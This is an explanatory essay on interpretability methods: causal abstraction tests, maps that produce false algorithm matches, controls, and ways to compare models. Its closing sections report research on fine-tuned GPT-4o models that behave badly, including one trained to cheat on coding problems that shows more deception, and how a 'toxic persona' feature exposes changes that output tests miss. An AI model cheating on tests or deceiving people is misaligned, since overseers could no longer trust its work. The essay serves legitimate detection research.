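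The hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the tester rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the network answers "yes", and every other swap works too. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation. It found one with 100% accuracy for a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

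Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, shows that whether two models count as equivalent can depend on which interventions a test permits. The task is addition modulo 5, in which totals wrap round, so that 3 + 4 gives 2, and there are 25 pairs of inputs. For each pair, a model gives probabilities to five possible answers, and these can vary in four independent ways because they must add up to 1. A lookup table can change each pair's probabilities separately, which allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes. A shared rule allows only 4, because it sets each answer's probability from the gap between that answer and the correct one, in the same way for every pair. The table and the rule can give exactly the same probabilities, but changing the rule affects all 25 pairs, while changing one entry in the table affects only one pair.

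Lžičař measured this number in a trained network and got 100 when all the weights could vary freely and 4 when only changes that fit the shared rule counted. Untrained networks gave the same two numbers, so the measurement reflects the changes the tester allows, not the method the network has learned.

In another experiment, Lžičař compiled short programs into transformers, so the correct internal sites were known in advance. Each candidate site was a pair of directions in the activations. The correct pair explained the network's responses almost perfectly, and better than any of 500 random pairs, if the test could only strengthen or weaken each direction separately. When the test could also mix the two directions, the correct pair no longer stood out in three of the four cases.

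### Maps that can match anything

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The tester swaps some of these coordinates, then converts the result back into activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

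- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The tester can divide up the network's neurons in a way that fits the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently powerful map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them. After a swap, it can select activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. The map then does the calculation that the tester attributes to the network. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, saying that two networks use the same algorithm means only that both solve the task.

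The right network doesn't satisfy the second assumption. For both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), it stores x = 1 and y + z = 5, but x + y is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. No map can recover x + y from the two stored numbers, so the right network can't pass as one that adds x and y first. Large networks usually keep much more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if they calculate without rounding.

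Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on a task with names. After "Ana and Ben went to a café. Ben gave the bill to", the model should continue with "Ana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the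 most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

### Matches through spurious pathways

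Linear maps can't do arbitrary calculations, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still produce a false match. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron to the right network that stores y but has no outgoing connections. It can't affect the output. The network now stores x, y + z and y, and a tester can define three new coordinates:

- u = x + y, the first value plus the third
- v = z, the second value minus the third
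- w = y, the third value

This map is linear and reversible, and the network's output equals u + v. Swapping u therefore always gives the source's x + y plus the base's z, which is what the algorithm that adds x and y first would give. The right network now passes on all million pairs of digits, although it still adds y and z first and still returns 20 for 10, 10 and 0.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies false matches of this kind, which arise when a map links two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always link the two if the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction and the second steers the output strongly enough.

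They built a deliberately absurd case in Pythia-1B. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender. Yet they found a linear map under which swapping a masculine subject for a feminine one made a plural verb much more likely.

A more realistic case concerns how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model has an internal variable for carrying a 1 to the tens column. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying this variable from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had found no rotation that did this. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a slightly more flexible linear map, which might have looked like a discovery about how the model adds. Two further checks count against that:

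- Removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.
- Maps of the same kind could also make the carry change the answer by any other number from 1 to 9, with a success rate of at least 96.6%. Nobody thinks the model carries a 7.

Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test is not conclusive by itself. The model may also represent the carry in some other way. But if a map can make the carry change the answer by 7 almost as easily as by 10, the map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

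### Simple maps and held-out inputs

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that a reasonable test would never have allowed unrestricted maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats an explanation of a computation as a causal explanation, which should let us work out what would happen if things were different. A map that merely fits swaps the tester has already made doesn't let us do that. The tester should therefore use a simple map and measure its accuracy on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

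The 2025 experiments partly support this reply. On the task with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Using only simple maps and testing them on held-out inputs can therefore rule out some maps that have memorized examples or that do the calculation themselves.

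However, restricted maps can miss variables that the network stores. A linear map, for example, can find a variable only if the network stores it linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways. A failed match may show only that the tester's maps were too simple, just as the network with two hidden neurons failed the test until the tester tried a rotation.

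The restriction also doesn't rule out spurious pathways. The map for the right network is linear and works on every digit input, so testing it on held-out inputs would not reveal the spurious pathway. A rotation can't produce this match, because it can't read a value from one direction and write it along another. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also produce spurious matches.

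They also tested a map that made a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the sentence positive or negative, regardless of the adjectives. They fitted the map on sentences with words such as "movie", "meal" and "awful", then tested it on sentences with other nouns and adjectives. Swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. Success on held-out inputs shows that a map has captured something general about the network's activations, but the network may not normally use the pathway involved.

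A tester can check for this with controls. The same kind of map should fail on an untrained network and on an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't use. Removing the variable should usually damage performance on the task if the network really uses it. The tester can also look at where the inputs lie before any swap. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine match, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

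### Comparing the internals of two models

Interchange interventions need a hypothesis about the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without such a hypothesis. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations are closer to its own variants' activations or to the other model's. The score is 0 if the model's own variants are always closer and 1 if its variants and the other model are closer equally often.

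They tried this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were more than 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, though a question-by-question comparison might have shown some of it.

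Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with names, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Developers more often want to know what has changed between two versions of one model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused bad behaviour. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally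 questionable characters.

This feature revealed changes that the researchers' main test for bad behaviour missed. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the test. Bad behaviour appeared in the test only when the share of bad data reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the data. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding problems but scored 0% on the same test.

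The cheating model did show more deception in other tests, so a wider set of output tests would have caught it. The researchers had also found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only their activity on the fine-tuning data, this feature was still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize its importance. The researchers say they don't know how well the rest of the method would work without a known problem to look for.

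Some hidden changes are also visible without access to activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to every possible next token, and finds traces of fine-tuning even in text unrelated to the intended change in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. After some improvements, the language-model method did about as well overall and typically found more abstract differences. Looking inside therefore has the clearest advantage when a change has not yet affected the outputs that the tester samples, as with the 5% of bad data.
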